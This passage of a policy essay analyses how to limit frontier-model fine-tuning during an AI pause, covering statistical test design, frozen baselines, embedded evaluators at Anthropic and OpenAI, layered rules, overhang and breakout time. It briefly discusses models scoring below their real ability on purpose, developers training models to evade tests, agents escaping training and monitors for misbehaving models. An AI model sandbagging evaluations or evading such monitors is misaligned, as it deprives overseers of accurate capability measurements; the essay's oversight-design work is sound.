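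The rule must also fix the method of calculation in advance. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic had said in August that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. If the legal limit had been two, the choice of method could have determined whether Anthropic was found to have exceeded it.

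### Many tests and many attempts

Most rules would use several tests, and each could raise a false alarm. If an evaluator runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level on an unchanged model, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

Making each test stricter, with a false-alarm rate of 0.25%, lowers the overall chance of a false alarm to about 5%, but each test then needs about 3,200 questions to catch a two-point rise as reliably as before. It takes less work to run the ordinary tests first and repeat only those that indicate a rise, using new questions. On average, an unchanged model gives a false alarm on one test in 20, so the second round is small enough to use 3,000 questions per test. The overall false-alarm rate is again about 5%, and the chance of catching a true two-point rise on any one test is still 78%.

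Extra tests hurt the developer even more if it has the burden of proof. An unchanged model with an 80% chance of passing each test would pass all 20 only about 1% of the time. Raising that to 80% would require a tolerance of 3.1 points with 1,500 questions per test. With four tests, 2.6 points would be enough, which is another reason to keep the list of dangerous abilities short.

A developer can also keep submitting versions until one passes by chance. Suppose it submits 20 slightly different versions whose true rise is exactly the tolerance. Each has a 5% chance of passing on a fresh set of questions, so there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. A rule should therefore limit the number of submissions, and an evaluator should take earlier failures into account when judging the next one.

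### Small rises that add up

If a regulator compared each version with the one before, a model could gain two points per release and go from 60% to 80% in ten releases without breaking the rule. A frozen baseline prevents this by limiting the total gain across all versions to the tolerance. A developer can still restore ability that the model lost in an earlier repair, which seems fair.

The regulator should keep the baseline model itself, not just its score. An evaluator can then retest the baseline with new questions and current tools whenever a new version arrives. It is enough to keep a sealed copy of the weights and a digital fingerprint that reveals any later change to them.

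Developers shouldn't be free to choose which model counts as the baseline. They often have unreleased models that are stronger than their public ones. If a developer could use its strongest model as the baseline for all the others, it could raise its public models to that level. This wouldn't advance the frontier, but it would give many more people access to the stronger abilities. It is safer to freeze a copy of every model that exists on the first day of the pause and compare each later version with the frozen model it came from.

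### Equal effort on both models

A model's score depends on how hard the evaluator tries to get good answers out of it. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem in one attempt, it has a 76% chance of solving it at least once in four independent attempts. If evaluators test the baseline in a hurry at the start of a pause, then test its successor a year later with better prompts and more attempts, the successor will seem to have improved even if it hasn't. A developer would prefer that evaluators work harder on the baseline than on the successor.

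The remedy is equal elicitation, in which evaluators test both models at the same time, with the same number of attempts, the same tools and the same budget for any extra training. An identical prompt may work better on the model it was developed on, so evaluators can instead search for a good prompt for each model with equal effort. Even so, models can score below their real ability, and evaluators have no fully reliable way to detect this.

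### New questions for every test

Fine-tuning data can contain test questions, by accident or on purpose. If 25 of the 500 questions get into the training data and the model memorises the answers, it will get about ten more right, since it would otherwise have missed 40% of them. This raises its score by two percentage points, so an honest developer with a careless data supplier could break the rule without making its model any more capable.

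Memorisation can also hide a real gain. Suppose the baseline model had memorised the answers to 100 of the 500 questions before the pause and therefore scored 68% instead of 60%. A developer could train the successor to forget those answers while improving its real ability by eight points, and it would still score 68%.

Private questions that neither model has seen solve both problems. If evaluators can still run a frozen baseline, they can change the questions for each test, because both models answer each new set. AI Futures Project likewise recommends including private benchmarks in a capability index to make it harder to game.

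Evaluators will mostly have to run the models on the developer's own computers, where the developer could record the questions. Unless the evaluators control the machine, they should use each set of questions only once. They would therefore have to keep writing new questions for as long as the rule applies, and 1,500 for every test is a lot of work. They could at least publish the old sets so that outsiders can judge whether the questions were any good.

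### Better tools and longer thinking

Scores can also rise without any training if developers improve the harness, the software that gives an agent's model tools and feeds the results back to it. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says a better harness could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

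To separate the effects of training and tools, an evaluator can test both models with both harnesses. A hypothetical result:

| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen baseline | 60% | 66% |
| Fine-tuned version | 61% | 70% |

The rule should compare the baseline with the fine-tuned model using each harness in turn, and apply the tolerance to the larger difference, which here is four points. Comparing the old product with the new one would show a rise of ten points, but the fine-tuning isn't responsible for all of it, because the new harness alone raises the baseline's score by six. Testing both models only with the old harness would show a rise of one point, and would miss that the fine-tuning had taught the model to make better use of the new tools.

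Longer thinking alone can raise a score, as it did for s1, but fine-tuning can also teach a model to use thinking time better. A test that allows only short answers would miss that improvement, so evaluators should compare the models at both a low and a high token limit. No limit on fine-tuning covers gains from tools or thinking time alone, so restricting those gains requires a separate rule.

### Who could run the tests

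The developer has the models, chips and staff to run the test, but it also has the most to gain if the model passes. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators into their offices under agreements whose terms give some idea of what independent testers could do.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR in October. Anthropic says it can't publish all safety-relevant information, some of which could help malicious actors or competitors, so it wants evaluators who know how tests can go wrong and hold no equity in the company. According to EconoTimes, six METR employees use company equipment and have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in predefined categories and decides what belongs in them. The earlier terms were stricter.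 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, though the company made no redactions.

METR's November study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research was a first demonstration of deep access. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and interviews with researchers. According to Brinsa, METR did not request or receive access to run the unreleased models itself. METR published its main conclusions, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

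OpenAI divided the work among four organisations, which it named on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms:

- **Apollo Research**, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, gets selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints (copies saved during training), training data and monitoring records. It will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.
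- **METR** gets samples of checkpoints and rollouts from OpenAI's largest RL run so far, to look for misaligned behaviour that the company's own monitors missed.
- **Goodfire** analyses the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some of what it learns.
- **Transluce** reviews OpenAI's alignment tests for six weeks, without payment.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the restrictions. Transluce's staff can use a few models, at least one of them internal, and can run some of their own tests. They can ask for more access and will report publicly what OpenAI refuses. But they can't publish results about internal-only models, and those results go only to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce calls the access "not comparable" to an employee's.

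None of these projects tests for a rise in capability, and such a test would need somewhat different access. The evaluators would have to run the frozen baseline and its successor themselves, on their own questions, and be able to fine-tune both. They would also need to be free to announce that a model had failed. Transluce's terms wouldn't allow that for an internal model, and during a pause a breach would probably occur first in one. But the result would be easier to publish than METR's evidence about Anthropic, because the measured difference, its standard error, the number of questions and the verdict reveal almost nothing about how the company trained the model.

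Critics in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) object that OpenAI's assessors have narrow scopes and no access to the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff also have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with employees the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and it expects to deepen its relationships with them. An evaluator can measure a score without reading anyone's messages, but can test only the models it knows about. Talking freely with employees is one of the better ways to find out about a version the company never submitted.

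Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. A fixed test with a fixed formula leaves less to the evaluator's judgement, so personal ties matter less. The company could still take away the evaluator's authority, so a pause would need to give evaluators a legal right to access the models. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators.

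Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people talk about verification and auditing before anyone has settled on methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. This is a strong objection to a rule based on risk estimates. It applies less to comparing two models on the same questions, which needs only standard statistics, though choosing good questions is hard.

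### Testing before training ends

A test of the finished model may come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing the final version could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because it happened much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks arise when a company uses a model internally, long before releasing it. With a compute ceiling, the developer at least knows the limit before fine-tuning starts.

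Evaluators can reduce the delay by testing checkpoints during training. On Toby Ord's curve, a 10% increase in RL compute adds about 0.7 points to a mathematics score. Testing the model after every 10% increase would require 24 tests as total RL compute grew from 10²² to 10²³ FLOP. If the curve held, the model could exceed the tolerance by no more than about 0.7 points before the next test.

Testing at this frequency takes little compute compared with a large run. For a model with 10¹¹ active parameters that writes 10⁴ tokens per answer, answering 1,500 questions takes about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Testing ten abilities on both models takes 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and 24 rounds take about 1.4 × 10²¹, or 1% of the compute of the earlier example RL run. A run as small as s1 takes less compute than a single round of tests, so the developer can just test the result before using it.

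If each of the 24 rounds covers many abilities, false alarms are almost certain. A failed interim test should therefore pause the run until evaluators have done a larger test on new questions. Long agent tasks and studies with human volunteers are too slow for interim testing, so evaluators would have to rely mostly on short questions and automated tasks until the end of the run.

OpenAI's agreements with METR and Apollo already include access to checkpoints, so evaluators could build on existing arrangements. But a better training method could produce a sudden jump in capability between tests. Testing also doesn't stop an agent from escaping, so the developer still needs a secure training environment, whatever the scores are.

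### What happens to a model that fails

A limit has little force if a developer may keep using a model that exceeds it. The rule needs to specify what happens next, for example:

> *If a model fails a test, the developer must stop training it and stop all use of it, inside the company as well as outside. An independent evaluator must retest it on new questions within 14 days. If it fails again, the developer must return to the last version that passed and delete the later versions and all data they generated.*

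The ban on internal use matters because a company could otherwise withhold the model from customers but still use it for AI research. The rule covers generated data because the developer could otherwise recover part of the gain by distillation. The retest comes before deletion because a false alarm shouldn't destroy months of safety work. If researchers need the failed model to understand what went wrong, an evaluator could keep a sealed copy, though a thief could steal it.

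AI Futures Project suggests that companies prepare for a training run that produces a more capable model than expected, and that they give a named person the power to withdraw a model. That would help here too, because a company under commercial pressure may otherwise spend the first week after a test arguing about the result. Somebody outside the company needs to settle disputes about whether a test was fair. Larsen and colleagues support a perplexity limit only if a reasonable third party judges compliance, and the same condition makes sense for any measured limit.

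If a public model runs only on the developer's own servers, the developer can switch customers back to an earlier version within hours. It can't do this once it has published the weights, so an open-weight model should have to pass every test before its release, with the burden of proof on the developer.

The lost compute is itself a penalty, but its value depends on the size of the run. At the prices assumed earlier, discarding a run of 10²³ FLOP costs about $140,000, and discarding one of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million. The risk of losing $140 million gives a company good reason to test early, but a large company would hardly notice losing $140,000, so for small runs the rule needs fines or a temporary ban on further fine-tuning. The researchers would also keep what they learned from training the deleted model, so they could probably make it again faster once the pause ended.

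## Combining the limits in one rule

A test of the finished model can come too late, so a drafter may want to combine it with other limits, which fail on different runs. The table applies four limits to four invented fine-tuning runs, all on a base model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP:

| Run | FLOP | Test scores | 1% ceiling (5 × 10²⁴) | Fixed ceiling (10²³) | Task limit | Capability-change limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
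| Honesty training | 5 × 10²¹ | flat | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| RL on programming | 8 × 10²² | up | allowed | allowed | forbidden | fails after training |
| Fine-tuning on a stronger model's mathematics solutions | 10¹⁹ | up in mathematics | allowed | allowed | forbidden | fails after training |
| Large safety run | 2 × 10²³ | flat | allowed | forbidden | allowed | allowed |

The 1% ceiling stops none of the four runs, which together use only 6% of its allowance. The fixed ceiling stops the large safety run, which doesn't make the model more capable, but allows the two runs that do. The other two limits give the result a drafter would want in every row, but the task limit works only if the developer labels its runs honestly. For example, a developer could describe the programming run as teaching the model not to cheat on programming tests. The capability-change limit doesn't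 depend on labels, but it stops the two runs only after the more capable models exist.

These results depend partly on the example's numbers. Real honesty training might raise scores if it taught the model to notice its own mistakes. The 8 × 10²² FLOP for the programming run includes rollouts. If that figure covered only the training step, adding rollouts would bring the total to 1.07 × 10²³ FLOP, which exceeds the fixed ceiling. The large safety run uses RL, and a supervised version might easily fit under the ceiling. The mathematics run needs a stronger model to copy, which the developer of the world's best model doesn't have.

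### A rule in four layers

A developer can estimate compute before a run, but compute is a poor guide to capability. A drafter can therefore use compute to decide which runs somebody examines in advance, and purpose and test scores to decide which runs are acceptable. For example:

> *1. A developer must file every fine-tuning run on a covered model before it starts. Once the fine-tuning of a model during the pause would exceed 10²² FLOP in total, each further run needs approval.*
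>
> *2. Fine-tuning may use only listed methods, for listed purposes.*
>
> *3. Except to train or test it, nobody may use a fine-tuned version, inside or outside the company, until it has passed the capability tests.*
>
> *4. No covered model may receive more than 10²⁴ FLOP of fine-tuning in total during the pause.*

The rule would cover the most capable models of a few named developers. The numbers are illustrative, though monitoring in MIRI's draft treaty also begins at 10²² FLOP.

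The first layer doesn't stop any run by itself, but it lets someone outside the project review the programming run and the large safety run before they start. The developer only has to file the other two runs, if the model has had little other fine-tuning. The main drawback is delay. A run of 10²² FLOP costs only about $14,000, so a large developer might need many approvals a month, and a slow regulator would hold up repairs as well as upgrades. A resident inspector could check the filings against the company's workload logs.

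The list of methods and purposes lets a reviewer refuse the programming run before a more capable model exists. This matters because a finished model is much harder to control than a training run. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. A thief or a dishonest developer could therefore use a copy almost anywhere.

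Enforcing the list takes a lot of expert time because reviewers have to read code, data and RL tasks. Anthropic alone has thousands of RL environments (tasks together with the software that runs and scores them), according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), so reviewers could read only a sample. The reviews would also have a safety benefit, since Anthropic has evidence that faulty environments contributed to recent incidents.

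The tests catch the mathematics run, and the programming run if its developer has disguised it. The burden falls on honest developers, because about one in twenty unchanged models would fail even with the two rounds of testing described earlier. Outside evaluators could run the tests if they had access to both the new version and the frozen baseline.

Review and testing together would miss more disguised runs than their separate miss rates imply, because a developer that disguises a run also has a strong reason to train the model to do badly on the tests. With reviewers and tests each missing one disguised run in five, more than one in 25 would get past both, since one in 25 is the rate if the two failures are unrelated.

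The hard ceiling limits the damage when both fail. At 10²⁴ FLOP, it allows five runs as large as the safety run. On Toby Ord's curve, 10²⁴ FLOP of RL would add 32 points to the mathematics score of a model that has had only 10²² FLOP of RL, so a drafter might want a lower ceiling for models with little prior RL. A safety repair could need more compute than the ceiling allows, so somebody must have the power to grant exemptions. An auditor can check compliance with the ceiling mostly from chip and workload records, without judging a run's purpose or testing the model.

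*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* argues that slowdown measures should not be too blunt and that governments should be able to adjust them as evidence comes in. A layered rule is easier to adjust because results from one layer show how well another is working. For instance, if several approved runs fail the tests, the regulator knows its list is too generous and can shorten it.

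### How small a run can go unreviewed

At the prices assumed earlier, the mathematics run costs about $14. If review started at 10²² FLOP and there were no tests, a developer could do a thousand such runs without review. Lowering the threshold to 10¹⁹ FLOP would require reviewing nearly every experiment in the company.

It is better to set the floor by what happens to the model afterwards. Under the rule above, researchers can run as many small experiments as they like, as long as the company files them, which its logging software could do automatically. Reviewers read a random sample. A version needs testing only when somebody wants to use it for other work, and a developer can submit many small changes as one version. Even a full round of tests costs less than $100 of chip time, so new test questions and evaluators' time will run short long before compute does.

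Companies that let customers fine-tune their models need a different arrangement, because nobody can test thousands of customers' versions one by one. Evaluators could instead fine-tune the model through the company's service, using the best data they can find and staying within the limits that customers face, and measure how much its capabilities rise. If the rise exceeds the tolerance, the company would have to tighten those limits.

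None of this applies to weights already published, and the only remedy for that gap is to avoid publishing stronger models during the pause. Barnett would permit training with small compute budgets or in narrow, safe domains, if monitors can verify that chips run only approved work. But the safe budget shrinks as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if this trend continued.

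### What builds up during the pause

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines overhang as the extent to which leading developers could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and were allowed to. Each limit stores up something different:

| Limit | What developers can accumulate |
|---|---|
| Compute ceiling | chips they may not use for training, and RL environments and data for later runs |
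| Data, method and task limits | forbidden methods that they improve on small models, and forbidden data |
| Capability-change limit | chips, data, and any methods that would push a model past the tolerance |

Under a compute cap, developers can use better algorithms to get more capability from the same compute, so they use part of their progress as they make it. Under a strict capability-change limit, they have to hold back nearly all of it until the limit ends. Larsen and colleagues similarly say that a perplexity limit creates somewhat less overhang than a cap on general capabilities, because developers can keep improving models after pretraining. The limit that most reliably holds capability down therefore also leaves room for the largest jump when it ends.

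As a rough estimate, if developers' compute doubles every six months and algorithms get three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows 144-fold in two years, because developers have 16 times the compute and need a ninth as much for the same result. That increase comes on top of whatever they were holding back on the first day. A real pause would probably shrink it by reducing both investment and research. But the estimates of algorithmic progress that Barnett cites range from threefold to sixtyfold a year, and the top of that range would give an increase of more than 50,000-fold.

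Besides the software overhang, AI Futures Project worries about spare chips, especially in a long international agreement. It calls them "dry tinder" that could allow very fast progress once the agreement collapsed, and has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" to deal with them. Even if companies had to use all their compute to serve customers, they might produce training data in advance.

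There is a formal argument that catching up quickly can make a pause safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models two kinds of danger. One builds up for every month that a model of a given capability is in use. The other comes with each step up in capability and is the same whether the step is fast or slow. Suppose a developer pauses while its compute keeps growing, and safety researchers learn nothing in the meantime. When it resumes, it passes through each later level faster, so it spends less time with the most dangerous models. The total danger changes by

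(months of pause × monthly danger of the paused model) − (danger avoided by passing later levels faster)

In Gan's scenario, going from AI that automates software engineering to AI that surpasses top experts takes 18 months at full speed and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. A 12-month pause at the start changes the cumulative danger by 0.028 − 0.201 = −0.173, which lowers the chance of catastrophe to about 70%. Starting the pause after month 12.8 raises the chance, because by then the model the developer keeps running is itself dangerous.

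The result depends heavily on the assumption that a fast step is no more dangerous than a slow one. Gan says rapid catch-up could add risk if people need time between steps to test models and fix the problems they find. The model also assumes the danger ends when the 18 months of development are complete. The probabilities are the AI Futures Project's judgments, not estimates from data.

The case for delay is much stronger if safety research makes progress. In ten versions of the model, a pause in which the developer moved its capabilities compute to safety research lowered the chance of catastrophe by 21 to 68 percentage points. This supports Larsen and colleagues' view that a delay can be worthwhile despite the overhang. They add that the later burst of progress may never come, because governments could keep the limits or lift them gradually.

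The most practical answer seems to be lifting the limits gradually, which a layered rule allows. If a regulator tripled the hard ceiling every quarter instead of abolishing it, developers would take about 14 months to use a 144-fold increase, and evaluators could test models at each stage. The alternative is to restrict research so that methods don't accumulate. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some such restrictions for any pause of more than a few months.

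### Setting margins by breakout time

In nuclear arms control, breakout time is how long a country would need to produce enough material for a bomb if it abandoned its commitments. The 2015 agreement with Iran aimed to keep that time at a year or more. A drafter can set the margins of a pause the same way, by estimating how long a violator would need to get from the best permitted model to a dangerous one.

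For a capability-change limit, the arithmetic is simple. If a dangerous system is D index points above the frozen baseline, a violator gains r points a month, and other governments need B months to find out and respond, then

tolerance ≤ D − r × B

Epoch AI finds that the best models have gained about 14 index points a year since the first reasoning models. At that rate, if D is 20 points and governments need 12 months, the tolerance can be at most 6 points. If the violator progresses twice as fast, perhaps because AI does much of the research, the limit falls to −8 points. Today's best model would already be too close to the danger, so a pause would require withdrawing it, not just freezing it.

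The value of D is unknown. Scher and colleagues say the field has no reliable way to predict when a system will develop dangerous capabilities. The formula is still useful for showing how a slow response lowers the tolerance, which falls by 1.2 points for each extra month governments need.

The hard ceiling adds surprisingly little to breakout time at a large company. Suppose 10²⁵ FLOP of fine-tuning would turn a permitted model into a dangerous one. A company with 100,000 H100s could do that in three days, and lowering the hard ceiling from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP would add only about six hours. Safety then depends on how quickly somebody notices and whether they can switch off the chips. In OpenAI's new monitoring system, staff aim to receive an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity coming to light. For the most serious alerts, they are expected to pause the work unless they can rule out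 a false alarm within another 30 minutes. The system uses roughly 20% as much compute as the activity it monitors. OpenAI built it to catch misbehaving models, not managers who break a rule, but a similar system could alert an outside inspector, and three days would be enough time to act.

Hidden chips are slower but harder to notice. A secret cluster of 1,000 H100s would need about 290 days for the same 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers normally avoid very long runs because a competitor that starts later with better chips and methods can overtake them. A pause weakens this incentive to keep runs short, since it slows competitors too. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) assumes a practical limit of 740 days for developing a model and concludes that evaders could train near-frontier models in considerably less time.

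Breakout time also shrinks during the pause. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two countries that have both paused, one six months behind the other. Their AI models stay the same, but their compute doubles every six months. If the country that is behind starts a secret programme on the first day, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's level. If it starts a year into the pause, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7 months. Inspectors who take ten months to discover a violation would therefore discover the programme in time if it started on the first day, but not if it started a year later.

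Gan measures the time it takes to catch up with a rival, not the time it takes to reach a dangerous system, but having more chips shortens both times. A long pause therefore needs a tolerance that falls over time, faster detection, or a limit on buying new chips.

### A company's promise and a treaty between rivals

The same four layers deserve very different amounts of trust, depending on who has agreed to them:

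| Layer | Voluntary company pause | Treaty between rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Notice and approval | weak, because the company approves its own runs | useful at declared sites, useless at hidden ones |
| Methods and purposes | depends on the candour of staff | weak, because inspections expose secrets and governments can coach staff |
| Capability tests | the strongest layer, if outsiders run them | weak, because a state can withhold its best model |
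| Hard ceiling | weak, because the company can raise it | the strongest layer, because inspectors can count chips |

A company that pauses voluntarily writes the rule, applies it and can drop it. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had paused some training before its November delay. The company said it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in July. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called such pauses a good first step but told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. A company could partly provide this by publishing its ceiling and tolerance in advance, so that outsiders would notice if it changed them.

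Tests are more credible in this setting because the company usually wants to know what its model can do, and outside evaluators already work in its offices. A tired team explaining away a bad result under commercial pressure is a more likely failure than a second, secret training programme.

A national law adds penalties and protection for whistleblowers. AI Futures Project thinks embedded auditors and government enforcement would be enough to enforce it without special hardware, because companies are unlikely to tamper physically with chips in their own data centres. Time is a bigger constraint than enforcement. The group estimates that China is four to eight months behind the United States and would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, since much of its progress comes from American models and methods. A pause in the United States alone can therefore last about a year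 before the government has to choose between continuing it and keeping the country's lead.

Between rival states, hidden sites and tampering are realistic risks, and tests lose most of their value because a government could submit an unimproved model and keep a better one. Even if it deleted the better one, it might have no way to prove that to the other side. Barnett notes that the weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A treaty therefore has to rely mainly on tracking chips and on a low hard ceiling, even though this would block some useful safety work. AI Futures Project thinks that governments starting without preparation might each have to shut down most of their chips.

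Imperfect monitoring can be enough to make a treaty worth keeping. In Gan's example, both countries prefer a mutual pause to a race, and a 32% chance of discovery within the first 12 months is enough to deter cheating, though a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three. As the time to respond shrinks, deterring cheating requires more intensive monitoring, and after about 19 months the monitoring costs the countries more than the pause is worth to them. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to almost 32 months, and a verified commitment to match each other's safety research delays it to about 25. If the trailing country has as much compute as the leader, it can catch up in 4.4 months from the start, and the agreement is never worthwhile at the original monitoring cost. Gan chose the values that the countries put on winning, survival and monitoring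 for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts.
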